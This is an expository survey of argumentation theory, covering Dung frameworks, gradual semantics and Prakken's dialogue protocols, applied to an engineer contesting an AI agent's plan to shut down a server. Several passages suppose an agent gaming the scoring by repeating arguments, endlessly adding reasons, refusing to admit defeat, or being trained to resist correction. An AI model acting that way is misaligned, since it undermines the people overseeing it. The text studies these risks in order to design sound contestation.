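Following a default shouldn't change what the agent believes. The retrospective on Dung's paper distinguishes accepting from believing. For example, a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it is right. If the agent keeps the server on because the question is open, it should not record that the move failed.

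### Whether defeating an objection should restore the decision

Reinstatement seems obviously right in Dung's example. Two negotiators each blame the other's government for refusing to recognise theirs. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which justifies refusing to recognise it. The second negotiator's countercharge fails, and the first negotiator's complaint stands again.

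The philosopher John Horty challenged the general principle in work that includes *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). Bodanza and Alessio (2014) accept that reinstatement makes sense in the negotiators' case, but they also give a counterexample with three arguments: Tweety flies because it is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly because it is a penguin; and Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin, and magic penguins tend to fly. The third argument defeats the second and so reinstates the first. The conclusion that Tweety flies is true, but being a bird is still a bad reason to think that a penguin flies.

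A bad reason can also bring back a bad action. Suppose a company has three rules:

- If a server has been silent for 90 days, wipe its disks and switch it off.
- If a server has a half-yearly job, keep it on.
- If a server has a half-yearly job, it may be off between runs.

The second rule blocks the first. The third rule is an exception that defeats the second, so the agent's argument for wiping the disks is reinstated. But the third rule only permits switching the machine off, and wiping the disks could destroy the data for the next report. *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement* (Bodanza and Alessio, 2017) argues that trouble arises when the arguments in a chain of attacks differ in how specific they are and a less specific one is reinstated.

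Defenders of reinstatement can reply that these examples leave out an attack. Penguins are unusual birds, so the fact that Tweety is a penguin undercuts the inference from "bird" to "flies", whatever else is true of Tweety. In Pollock's system, too, conflicting statistics about a subclass undercut an inference from the wider class. Tweety's magic doesn't remove that objection, so the first argument stays defeated and the conclusion that Tweety flies rests on the magic. Likewise, the half-yearly job is a reason not to apply the 90-day rule at all, and permission to switch the server off between runs doesn't remove that reason.

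This reply works, but it leaves the designer or the objector to supply the missing attack. What they need to check is whether the answer to an objection shows that the objection is false or only makes an exception to it. C says that the job no longer runs on this server. If that is true, B has lost its premise, and A is no worse off than before anyone mentioned the job. In the disk-wiping case, the half-yearly job is still there. (Whether people in fact reason by reinstatement is a separate, experimental question.)

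### Self-attacking arguments and odd cycles

Suppose an entry in the server's log reads "entries in this log are unreliable". An argument that relies on this entry attacks A, which depends on the log, but it also attacks itself. It can't be in, because it would conflict with itself, or out, because it has no other attacker. Both it and A therefore stay undecided under grounded and preferred semantics, so one incoherent argument holds up the decision.

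A designer could remove self-attacking arguments before the evaluation. Baroni and colleagues describe two newer semantics, stage and CF2, under which A would also be accepted. But discarding the entry altogether seems hasty, since a log containing such a line is probably worth checking. The engineer can make the same point without the contradiction by finding evidence from outside the log, such as a fault notice from the maker of the logging tool.

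Longer circles cause a different problem, because the outcome can depend on the number of speakers. In Caminada's example, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is, and Elmo says that Bert is. The only complete extension is empty. A circle of four speakers would have two preferred extensions, each containing the arguments of two alternate speakers. Suppose the speakers are monitoring tools, each reporting that the next is faulty, and the case for a shutdown rests on the first tool. A credulous agent would go ahead with the shutdown if there were four tools but not if there were three, although the evidence is no better with four.

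Baroni and colleagues report that Pollock found this difference between odd and even circles problematic. CF2 semantics removes the difference by giving the circle of three an extension for each member. Caminada objects that nobody could defend such a position in a discussion. Someone who trusts the first tool has to reject the third, because the third reports that the first is faulty. But their only ground for doing so is the second tool's report, and the first tool reports that the second is faulty.

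This is a good reason not to shut down a server based on one of three tools, but it doesn't show that four tools are enough. Trusting the first and third of four is consistent, but nothing outside the circle supports it. An agent that requires the grounded extension avoids the anomaly because it waits in both cases.

Three arguments that attack each other in a circle also have no stable extension. Dung argued that this need not be a flaw in the theory, using the example of a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next. No pairing among them is stable, so a model that produced one would be wrong. A program that relies on stable extensions still has to handle the case where there are none. If it shuts the server down whenever A is in every stable extension, it will also do so when no stable extension exists, because the condition is then trivially true. Baroni and colleagues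 therefore define sceptical acceptance only where at least one extension exists, and a program should check that one does before it acts.

### What the graph leaves out

Dung's framework treats arguments as points with no internal structure. This let Dung show that several existing logics, and parts of game theory, follow the same patterns. It also means that the same test decides which arguments stand, whether the agent or the engineer put them forward. But the gap in the log, the half-yearly report and the legal hold would each appear as one arrow pointing at A, so the agent would learn that A was rejected but not why.

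Wyner, Bench-Capon and Dunne (2013) argue in *On the Instantiation of Knowledge Bases in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* that the abstraction also hides different ideas of what an argument is, and that confusing these ideas causes difficulties when people fill in the points with actual arguments. For example, "A" could mean the whole case for the shutdown or only its last step, and an attack on one is not necessarily an attack on the other.

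The remedy is to keep the arguments' structure and use the graph only to evaluate them. Baroni and colleagues describe three stages: build the arguments and attacks from the available information, evaluate the graph, and work out which conclusions the accepted arguments support. If the first stage gives each sub-argument its own point in the graph, the labels show which sub-argument is at fault. The table uses the five steps of the ASPIC+ version and assumes that each objection succeeds and goes unanswered.

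| Step | Gap in the log | Half-yearly report | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the log is complete | out | in | in |
| A2: the log contains no queries | in | in | in |
| A3: no queries arrived | out | in | in |
| A4: the server is unused | out | out | in |
| A5: shut the server down | out | out | out |

The first "out" in each column is the step that the agent needs to correct.

The third stage matters because a conclusion can still stand after one of the arguments for it is defeated. If the server's owner has also asked for the shutdown, the engineer's objection to the 90-day rule doesn't affect that second argument, and the agent may still shut the server down. An engineer who saw only that A was out could wrongly believe that the server would stay up.

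Even with the structure restored, the graph doesn't record how strong an argument is. One undefeated attacker keeps an argument from being accepted, however many other arguments support the same conclusion. This is one reason some researchers give arguments numerical strengths instead.

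## Numerical argument strengths and what they guarantee the objector

With numerical strengths, an objection can weaken an argument without defeating it, and several weak reasons can add up to a strong one. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, attack and support relations between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which is its strength before considering the others. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1, from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. The decision then depends on whether a final strength passes a threshold. For example, an agent might shut a server down only if the final strength of "shut the server down" is above 0.5.

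### How DF-QuAD computes a strength

A common gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It works as follows for an argument with base score v0:

1. Combine the strengths of its attackers, v1 to vn, into one number: va = 1 − (1 − v1)(1 − v2)…(1 − vn). If it has no attackers, va = 0.
2. Combine the strengths of its supporters into vs in the same way.
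3. If va = vs, the strength is v0.
4. If va > vs, the strength is v0 − v0 × (va − vs).
5. If vs > va, the strength is v0 + (1 − v0) × (vs − va).

An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base score, so the calculation starts with those arguments and works towards the claim.

Suppose the claim "shut the server down" has a base score of 0.5, which favours neither side. The supporting argument, "the log shows no queries for 90 days", has a base score of 0.8, and the attacking argument, "restoring the server would take a day", has a base score of 0.3. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.5, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the agent shuts the server down.

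The engineer now objects that the log was off for part of that time. If this objection has a score of 0.9, the supporter's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The attacker is then stronger than the supporter by 0.22, which lowers the claim's strength to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39, and the server stays on.

If the same objection scores only 0.3, it lowers the supporter's strength to 0.56 and the claim ends at 0.63, so the server still shuts down. To stop the shutdown, the objection needs a score of at least 0.625, which makes the supporter no stronger than the attacker.

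Numerical strengths also help when the agent relies on four weak signs of disuse instead of one strong one. If each sign has a strength of 0.4, their combined strength is 0.87, which puts the claim at 0.79. If the engineer completely refutes one sign by showing that the server's owner still works at the company, the combined strength of the other three is 0.78, and the claim falls only to 0.74. This small drop is reasonable if the signs are independent. If two of them come from the same logging tool, the formula counts one piece of evidence twice.

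### Quadratic energy semantics

Quadratic energy semantics adds strengths instead of multiplying them. The energy E of an argument is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. Its strength is v0 + (1 − v0) × h(E) if E is positive and v0 − v0 × h(−E) if E is negative, where h(x) = x² / (1 + x²). The table shows the strength of the claim under both rules.

| Objections to the supporter | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
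|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| One scored 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| One scored 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| One scored 1 | 0.35 | 0.505 |
| Two scored 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Under quadratic energy, no single objection to the supporter can stop the shutdown, even one with the maximum strength of 1. Such an objection only halves the supporter's strength, from 0.8 to 0.4, which still outweighs the 0.3 on the other side, so the engineer would need a second objection.

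Researchers disagree about which rule is best. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, consider a claim with a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9, and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a third rule, the Euler-based semantics. (They give 0.62 for a fourth, the MLP-based semantics, but their own formula for it yields 0.35.)

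They also object that under quadratic energy only the difference between the two sides matters. A claim with a base score of 1 falls to 0.2 whether it has two certain attackers and no supporters or seven certain attackers and five certain supporters, although the second dispute is almost even. One version of their alternative gives 0.9 in the second case. The drawback for an objector is that an agent could then neutralise two certain objections by raising five more points on each side.

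### Two contestability properties

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a semantics should guarantee to someone who disputes a verdict. It first classifies each argument as pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and as con if the number is odd. The engineer's objection is con because it attacks an argument that supports the claim. A colleague's reply to the engineer would be pro, because its path contains two attacks.

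- *Base score contestability:* raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it.
- *Argument relation contestability:* adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. They trace a change in an argument's base score along the path to the claim. Each support on the path keeps the direction of the change, and each attack reverses it. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its base score from 0, so the second property follows from the first.

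An objection therefore can't backfire. An engineer who types the same objection into a chat with a language model has no such guarantee. But "never raises" means that the objection may change nothing, and neither property guarantees that a good objection will move the claim across the threshold.

For quadratic energy, Freedman and colleagues state stricter versions, in which the claim's strength must change unless it is already 1. These versions need a further exception for arguments with a base score of 0, which an attack can't weaken. The table shows that a guaranteed change may also be of little use to the objector, since the engineer's objection fails to save the server only under the semantics that guarantees it an effect.

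The proofs also assume that each argument has exactly one path to the claim. Suppose the log contains a recent login, which counts against the shutdown, and the engineer argues that the log is unreliable. That objection weakens both the argument from silence and the argument from the login, so it is con along one path and pro along the other. The properties don't determine which effect is larger.

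### Scores that block an objection

Under DF-QuAD, one supporter with a strength of 1 makes all the other supporters irrelevant. Suppose the agent adds a second argument for the shutdown, "the owner asked for it", and scores it at 1. The claim's strength is 0.85 both before and after the engineer refutes the argument from the log. That is reasonable if the owner did ask. If the 1 is a careless estimate, the engineer has to find and attack that argument before any other objection to the agent's reasons can have an effect.

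If an attacker and a supporter of the claim both have a strength of 1, they cancel out and the claim returns to its base score. Alfano and colleagues point out that this holds however many there are on each side, so ten attackers with a strength of 1 have no more effect than one. Under the Euler-based and MLP-based semantics, a claim with a base score of 1 stays at 1 whatever attacks it, so a designer who gives "shut the server down" a base score of 1 makes that decision impossible to contest.

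A related property, open-mindedness, requires an argument's strength to eventually approach 0 or 1 if one keeps adding attackers or supporters. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (Spieler, Potyka and Staab, 2021) lists it as a property that quadratic energy satisfies and DF-QuAD doesn't. Suppose the shutdown claim has a base score of 0.7 and its supporter still has a strength of 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, no number of direct attacks on the claim can bring its strength below 0.56, so the server goes down regardless. The engineer can stop the shutdown only by attacking the supporter.

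This is a serious problem for the legal hold, which attacks the conclusion directly and leaves the evidence of disuse intact. Even a hold scored at 1 would fail here. With a base score of 0.5, the hold would work under DF-QuAD, because an attacker scored at 1 keeps the claim at or below its base score. It might fail under quadratic energy, where two supporters at 0.8 would bring the claim to 0.54. A prohibition should therefore be a separate condition on acting rather than another score in the calculation.

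### False objections

A gradual semantics uses only the scores and the links between arguments, so the contestability properties hold for false objections too. If the engineer is wrong about the log but the objection has a score of 0.9, the claim's strength falls to 0.39, as it would if the engineer were right.

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a system wrongly labels a claim false. A user notices a fallacy in the argument against the claim and lowers that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5. The label then changes to true. If the argument had been sound and the claim false, the same edit would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

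The main protection is that others can answer the objection. Suppose a colleague replies with a system record showing that the log was running throughout, and this reply has a score of 0.8. The objection's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.18, the supporting argument recovers to 0.66, and the claim rises to 0.68, so the shutdown can go ahead.

In Dung's framework, an undefeated reply would have restored the original argument completely. Here the claim stays below the 0.75 it had before the objection. That makes sense while the reply is uncertain, but the losses add up. Five false objections of this kind, each with an equally good reply, would still bring the claim just below 0.5 and stop the shutdown. Someone who wants to keep a useless server could therefore do so by raising enough false objections. Once the participants have established that an objection is false, they should remove it or set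 its score to 0.

The agent can also exploit repetition. If it states the argument from the log in three wordings, each with a strength of 0.8, and the engineer's objection attacks only one of them, the claim's strength stays at 0.83. A system should merge arguments that rest on the same evidence, or at least apply an objection against one to all of them.

### Who should score an objection

The engineer's objection stopped the shutdown when its strength was set at 0.9 but not when it was set at 0.3, so whoever sets the score largely decides the outcome. If the agent sets it, the objector has to persuade the same agent whose judgement is in question.

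Language models also tend to score arguments badly. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are biased towards scores of exactly 0 or 1 and often give 0.8 or more regardless of an argument's quality. Extreme scores can make the final strengths insensitive to attack and support, for the reasons above. The ARGORA system, in which language models argue about a question, keeps every score strictly between 0 and 1 and averages separate ratings for relevance, evidence and logic.

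*MArgE* (2025) describes another method, in which a model chooses a verbal label and the system converts it to a number. "Certain" becomes 0.95, which avoids scores of 1. The instructions include considering whether an argument is factually grounded, but the label expresses how persuasive the argument is, and a false objection can be persuasive.

Letting objectors score their own objections has the opposite problem. A confident engineer could enter 1 every time, and under DF-QuAD an objection with a score of 1 reduces the target argument's strength to 0. Averaging several people's scores might help, but Freedman and colleagues expect human ratings of the same argument to vary widely.

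In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023), each participant keeps a separate QBAF with their own scores while they exchange arguments. In the server case, the claim might score 0.39 in the engineer's framework and 0.63 in the agent's. Both can then see that they disagree about how much to trust one statement about the log, which they could check. If they can't settle the disagreement, somebody still has to decide whose framework controls the server.

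For an agent with real powers, the organisation should probably set scores in advance by type of evidence. A statement from the person who runs the logging system might get 0.9 and an unattributed rumour 0.3. The agent could argue against the objection, like anyone else, but could not lower the objection's score. For irreversible actions, the organisation could use the objector's score until someone has checked the facts. Some false objections would then delay a shutdown, but a delay usually does less harm than losing data.

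### Working back from a wanted verdict

A person may know what the result should be without knowing which number is wrong. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each attack and support a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the strength of the attacking or supporting argument by that weight. The base score then expresses how much to believe an argument, and the weight expresses how relevant it is. "Restoring the server would take a day" might be certain but not very important, so it could have a base score of 1 and a weight of 0.3, which would have the same effect as the earlier single score of 0.3.

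Yin and colleagues' contestability problem is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength, but no weights can produce some strengths. After the engineer's objection at 0.9, different weights could give the server claim any strength from 0.35, with no weight on its supporter, to 0.90, with no weight on any attack. Yin and colleagues show how to find these limits and prove that, if the semantics is continuous, every value between them is attainable.

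Their method finds the weights using gradients, which measure how fast the claim's strength changes as each weight changes. To estimate a gradient, a program raises one weight by 0.00001, recomputes the claim's strength, divides the change by 0.00001, and restores the weight. After doing this for every link, it adjusts all the weights in proportion to their gradients, keeping them between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the claim's strength is within 0.01 of the target or it has completed 1,000 rounds. If it fails, it tries again from different starting weights.

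Yin and colleagues tested this method on randomly generated graphs without cycles. Some had 10 to 100 arguments and resembled those in recommendation systems, while others were denser and had layers like a neural network. The method reached the target strength every time, usually at the first attempt. In the tests on recommendation-style graphs, they set the target halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths, so a solution always existed. They left user studies to future work, so these results don't show whether people would want the changes the method finds.

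The server case shows why they might not. Suppose all the weights are 1, the claim's strength is 0.39 after the engineer's objection, and a manager wants it above 0.5. The gradient is −0.36 for the objection's link, −0.15 for the attack from the cost of restoring the server, and 0.04 for the support from the log, so the program will reduce the weight of the engineer's objection most. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.69 is enough to restore the shutdown decision, although nobody has learned anything new about the log.

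Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for the smallest total change to base scores, rather than weights, that puts certain arguments in a desired order of strength. If we apply the same measure to the server's threshold, the smallest change that restores the shutdown is to raise the base score of "shut the server down" from 0.5 to about 0.65, which means assuming more of the conclusion at the start.

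Kampik and colleagues' method usefully lets the user restrict which arguments' scores may change. A company could allow changes only where someone has produced new evidence. The search may then find no solution, and the paper proves that in some cases none exists, for example when none of the changeable arguments has a path to the arguments in question. In tests on random graphs, the search always or almost always succeeded when every score could change, but succeeded less often when only some could. A failed search doesn't prove that the verdict can't be reached, because the program may have missed a solution.

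Working backwards from a desired result can be correction or rationalisation, depending on what the numbers represent and who has authority over them. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a system rates a film 0.827 and the user thinks the rating should be 0.3. The weights represent that user's tastes, so the user's verdict is good evidence that the weights are wrong. In the server case, however, a manager's wish for a shutdown isn't evidence about whether the log was running.

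The calculation can still show the manager what the dispute depends on. Here, the shutdown requires giving the objection less than 70% of its weight, and someone can then look for a reason to do so. The reason should make sense to a person who doesn't know which verdict it favours, and the new weight should give sensible results for other servers. For future work, Yin and colleagues propose the related problem of finding one set of weights that gives the desired strengths in several cases at once. This would make it harder to adjust the weights just to win one argument, although people could still choose convenient cases.

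### Strength over the course of a dialogue

In the server example, the claim's strength started at 0.75, fell to 0.39 after the engineer's objection and rose to 0.68 after the colleague's reply. *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines properties of such sequences. It treats a dialogue as a series of graphs, chooses a set of topic arguments that appear in every graph, and fixes a credibility threshold.

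- *Safety:* every topic argument is at or above the threshold in every graph.
- *Liveness:* every topic argument is at or above the threshold in the last graph.
- *Oscillation:* every topic argument crosses the threshold at least once.

With a threshold of 0.5, the shutdown claim is live but not safe, and it oscillates because it crosses the threshold twice. If the dialogue had ended after the engineer spoke, the claim would not have been live either. Liveness therefore depends on who gets the last turn, so a protocol that lets the agent close the discussion gives the agent an advantage.

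A claim can be "safe" in this sense even if the action is harmful. It may have survived serious objections, or its scores may have meant that no objection could have changed it. An engineer should be suspicious if an agent's claims are always safe. Oscillation may be the more useful warning, since it shows the decision depends on a point people are still disputing.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe set of arguments is always live and never oscillates. A live set is not always safe, but it is when the dialogue has only one graph, or when the new arguments never attack or support the old ones and the semantics is of a standard type that includes DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. These cases matter little to an objector, who wants to affect an existing argument.

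They also define three kinds of fairness for a set of topic arguments. A set is ideally fair if the safety of one member implies that all are safe, live fair if the liveness of one implies that all are live, and cautiously fair if the safety of one implies that all are live. Ideal fairness and live fairness each imply cautious fairness. These definitions concern equal success, not equal opportunity to speak or equal treatment of equally good evidence. A fair result in this sense would be bad if the topic arguments were "the log was on" and "the log was off", since only one can be true.

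Two further measures express fairness as a number. In the example for these measures, two arguments reach the threshold in two of three graphs, and a third argument reaches it in all three. The measure based on Shannon entropy gives 0.98, where 1 means perfect equality. The measure based on the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, gives 0.46, where 0 means perfect equality. The Gini-based score is a poor way to compare a short dialogue with a long one because it depends on length. If the same three graphs occurred twice in a row, it would rise to 0.76, while the entropy score would stay the same.

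Ganguly and colleagues offer these properties mainly as tools for analysing particular dialogues, because general guarantees are hard to prove. In one of their graphs, a single argument affects two topic arguments along several paths. As that argument's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, one topic argument gets stronger and then weaker, while the other gets weaker and then stronger. An engineer who adds more evidence for the same point could therefore help their case at first and harm it later.

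## Persuasion dialogues: moves, commitments and outcomes

A dialogue protocol governs how people make the arguments that a semantics then evaluates, and the right protocol depends on what the participants want from the exchange. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by their goals. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) summarises these goals, and the table gives its summary with an example of each type from the company that owns the server.

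| Type | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Resolve a difference of opinion | The agent says it should shut the server down, and the engineer doubts it |
| Negotiation | Resolve a conflict of interest with a deal | Two teams want the same spare machine |
| Information seeking | Pass on information | The engineer asks when the last query arrived |
| Deliberation | Decide on a course of action | The agent and the engineer look for ways to cut costs |
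| Inquiry | Increase knowledge and agreement | They investigate why the log is silent |
| Quarrel | Fight with words | Two engineers blame each other for an outage |

The agent and the engineer are having a persuasion dialogue because the agent starts with a position on what to do and the engineer doubts it. If neither had a plan yet, they would be deliberating. Dialogues can change type. People deliberating about costs may discover that they disagree about whether a server is in use, and try to persuade each other about that before returning to costs.

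A participant in a persuasion dialogue can be for a claim, against it or doubtful, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that anybody needs the server. Prakken points out that persuasion between two people is a zero-sum game, because one side wins only if the other gives up its point of view. The zero-sum model suits a courtroom better than the server case, where the company gains if the agent loses an argument that rests on a false premise. Developers who trained an agent to win such dialogues would be training it to resist correction.

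### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken describes dialogue systems in terms of a few common parts:

- The *topic language* contains the statements that participants can argue about, such as "the log is complete".
- The *communication language* contains the moves they can make with those statements, such as claiming or questioning them.
- The *protocol* determines which moves are legal at each point, including whose turn it is and when the dialogue ends.
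- The *effect rules* determine how each move changes a participant's commitments.
- The *outcome rules* determine who has won and who has lost.

The proponent defends the claim, the opponent doubts it, and any other participants are neutral third parties. A system can also include a context, which is knowledge that everyone must accept throughout the dialogue. If the company put its policy on unused servers in the context, the engineer could dispute whether the policy applies to this server but not the policy itself.

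Commitments are different from beliefs. A defendant can maintain their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty. The commitment store therefore records what an agent has to answer for, and it isn't evidence of how the agent reached its decision.

### Moves that attack and moves that surrender

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) sets out a protocol in which every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other participant, either attacking it or surrendering to it.

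| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Why p? | Concede p | Add p |
| Why p? | Give an argument for p | Retract p | No change |
| p since q | Why q? or a counterargument | Concede q; concede p, unless the argument answered a "why" | Add p and q |
| Concede p | None | None | Add p |
| Retract p | None | None | Remove p |

Participants can't make the same reply to the same move twice, or concede a point and then attack it in reply to the same move. The opponent can answer a bare claim only by asking why or conceding. An engineer who already knows about the half-yearly report must therefore ask for the agent's reasons before raising it. This takes an extra turn, but it puts the agent's reasons on record.

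At any stage, each attacking move (the opening move counts as one) is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. An unanswered move is therefore in, and one can work out the rest by going backwards from the latest replies. Unlike the labelling method for the grounded extension, this calculation never leaves a move undecided in a finite dialogue, because each reply points back to an earlier move and so attacks can't run in a circle. Conceding one premise doesn't surrender to the whole argument, since the person conceding it may still want to attack another part.

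The proponent is winning while the opening move is in, and the opponent is winning while it is out. To keep the dialogue focused, the stricter version of Prakken's protocol allows an attack only if it is relevant, meaning that it changes the opening move's status. A surrender is relevant if an attack in the same place would have been. The turn passes as soon as a speaker takes the lead, so it is always the losing side's turn. That side may make any number of relevant surrenders, followed by one successful attack.

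### The server dispute move by move

Here is the dispute under the stricter version. The agent is the proponent and the engineer the opponent.

| Move | Reply to | Change in speaker's commitments | Opening claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent claims that it should shut the server down | – | Add "shut it down" | In |
| 2. The engineer asks why | 1 | None | Out |
| 3. The agent argues that the log is complete and contains no queries for 90 days, so the server is unused, so it should shut it down | 2 | Add "the log is complete" and "the log contains no queries" | In |
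| 4. The engineer asks why the agent thinks the log is complete | 3 | None | Out |
| 5. The agent answers that the logging service reported no outages | 4 | Add "no reported outages" | In |
| 6. The engineer concedes that the log is complete | 3 | Add "the log is complete" | In |
| 7. The engineer argues that 90 days of silence don't show disuse here, since the server's only job is a half-yearly report | 3 | Add "its only job is half-yearly" and "the 90-day rule doesn't apply" | Out |
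| 8. The agent argues that the server no longer has that job, since someone moved it last month | 7 | Add "someone moved the job" and "the server no longer has it" | In |
| 9. The engineer asks why the agent thinks someone moved it | 8 | None | Out |
| 10. The agent finds no trace of the job on the new server and retracts "someone moved the job" | 9 | Remove "someone moved the job" | Out |

Move 4 challenges a premise, move 7 is an undercutting argument, and move 10 is a retraction. The status after move 9 can be checked by working backwards from that move. Nobody has answered move 9, so it is in and move 8 is out. Move 8 was the only attack on move 7, so move 7 is in and move 3 is out. Move 3 was the agent's only answer to move 2, so move 2 is in and the opening claim is out. The retraction doesn't change these statuses, but it prevents the agent from defending the same premise against the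 same challenge again.

The agent gave its whole chain of reasoning in move 3, and this limited the engineer's options. A "why" can target only a claim or a premise, and "the server is unused" was an intermediate conclusion, so the engineer needed a counterargument to dispute it. If the agent had argued one inference at a time, "the server is unused" would have been a premise, and the engineer could have asked why. A system for correcting agents should probably require them to argue in single steps.

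After move 10, the agent's opening claim is out, but the agent is still committed to shutting the server down. It is also committed to "the server no longer has the job", even though it has retracted its only reason for saying so. Retracting a premise doesn't remove the conclusion drawn from it, and the agent can't retract the conclusion separately because participants can retract only what someone has challenged. Prakken acknowledges this tension between replies, which affect one line of the dialogue, and commitments, which apply to all of it. Whatever controls the server should therefore check the status of the opening claim, not the commitment store.

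The status also matters because an agent may refuse to admit defeat. Under the traditional rule, a persuasion dialogue ends only when the proponent retracts the main claim or the opponent concedes it, so someone who never gives in can't lose. By Prakken's definition, the engineer is winning after move 10 whether or not the agent admits it.

Move 6 could cause trouble later if the engineer discovers, an hour afterwards, that someone had switched the log off. The engineer conceded the premise in reply to move 3, so they can't attack it there. They can still attack move 5, but only because they asked for a reason before conceding. If the system also uses an optional rule that each speaker's commitments must be consistent, the earlier concession prevents them from arguing at move 5 that the log is incomplete. Such rules stop debaters from changing their story, but an engineer who learns something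 new should be able to use it. Walton and Krabbe's system lets participants retract commitments that nobody has challenged, and a person objecting to an agent's decision needs the same freedom.

### Who has the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim or lose it. Prakken treats it as a burden to attack, which falls on whoever is currently losing. After move 2 the burden is on the agent, and its claim doesn't stand until the agent answers the engineer's question. Its answer in move 3 passes the burden to the engineer.

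Asking "why" creates no commitments, so the engineer needs no evidence to pause the shutdown. That is a sensible default for an action that may be irreversible. But the engineer also has the burden of proof for their own claims. If the agent had responded to move 7 by asking how the engineer knows that the report is the server's only job, and the engineer had no evidence, the objection would have failed and the shutdown would have gone ahead. An engineer who remembers a legal hold but can't find the notice could lose in the same way. A company may therefore want to divide the burden of proof unequally, for example by accepting an employee's statement about a legal hold until someone has asked the legal department.

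Prakken notes that a participant can also filibuster by challenging the premises of every new argument. The context can help prevent this, because nobody can challenge what it contains, but a company that puts too much there also blocks legitimate objections.

Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game models the stage before a civil trial when the parties identify the issues for the court. A party can respond to a challenge by challenging it in turn, which leaves the disputed claim for the trial. The agent could likewise put "the log is complete" on a list for a person to check and keep the server running until they have checked it.

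### Whether speakers may return to earlier moves

In the server dispute, moves 4, 6 and 7 all reply to move 3. Some protocols allow only one reply to each move. Under such a protocol, the engineer would have used up that reply on the less important question of whether the log was complete. The agent gave an acceptable answer, so the shutdown would have stood, and the engineer could no longer have mentioned the half-yearly report. Some of these strict protocols allow a reply to each premise, but this wouldn't have helped the engineer, because the report counts against the inference, not a premise.

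An answer can also make a new objection possible. Suppose the agent's main argument mentions that a shutdown will take the server's disks offline. The engineer raises the half-yearly report, and the agent answers that the report now runs on another machine, which reads its files from this server's disks. Together, these statements imply that the shutdown would break the report. If the engineer may reply to the main argument only once, they can't point this out, because they used that reply to raise the report. Prakken uses an abstract example of this kind to show that one-reply protocols can be unfair.

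Strict protocols work better when the possible arguments are few and known in advance. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) uses one to settle who has right of way when people and artificial agents share a space. The speakers alternate, and each move must attack the one before it. In one example, a driver with a green light nearly collides with a vehicle that has run a red one. The second vehicle can defend itself if it is an emergency vehicle, and otherwise it is at fault. The speakers have little reason to return to earlier moves in an argument this short, and little time to do so on the road.

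The agent also benefits from being free to return to earlier moves. After move 10 it is still the agent's turn, and it could go back to move 2 with a new argument, such as that the server's owner has asked for the shutdown. If that is true, the engineer should hear it. But a language model can keep producing reasons long after an engineer has run out of patience, and the relevance rule wouldn't stop it, because each new argument changes the status of the opening claim. Prakken expects people to be mostly rational and cooperative, but warns that self-interested software will explore every possibility to avoid losing. One solution is to let the engineer return to any move, but require the agent to give all its reasons at the start and let it add more only when new evidence arrives.

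The turn-taking rule can be a problem too. An engineer about to leave for the day may want to raise both the half-yearly report and the legal hold. Under the strict relevance rule, the turn passes to the agent after the first successful objection, so the second objection has to wait. Prakken also defines a weaker form of relevance that allows several attacks in one turn, and the other side must answer all of them. This suits people who can't reply to each other immediately, and it would probably suit most exchanges between agents and the people who supervise them.

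### When the winner's claim is acceptable

Winning a dialogue would mean little if it were unrelated to the quality of the arguments. A dialogue system is sound with respect to a semantics if every claim that wins is acceptable under that semantics. It is complete if every acceptable claim can win.

Prakken proves a result of this kind for grounded semantics. An argument counts as defended if every "why" directed at its premises has been answered and its speaker hasn't retracted any part of it. The proponent is winning exactly when the information in the defended arguments justifies an argument for the opening claim. The result holds for finite dialogues in which nobody concedes or retracts anything and the participants have made every counterargument that follows from what they have said. It also requires that an argument that defeats another still does so after someone adds support for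 the premises of either one. Ranking arguments by their weakest link doesn't guarantee this.

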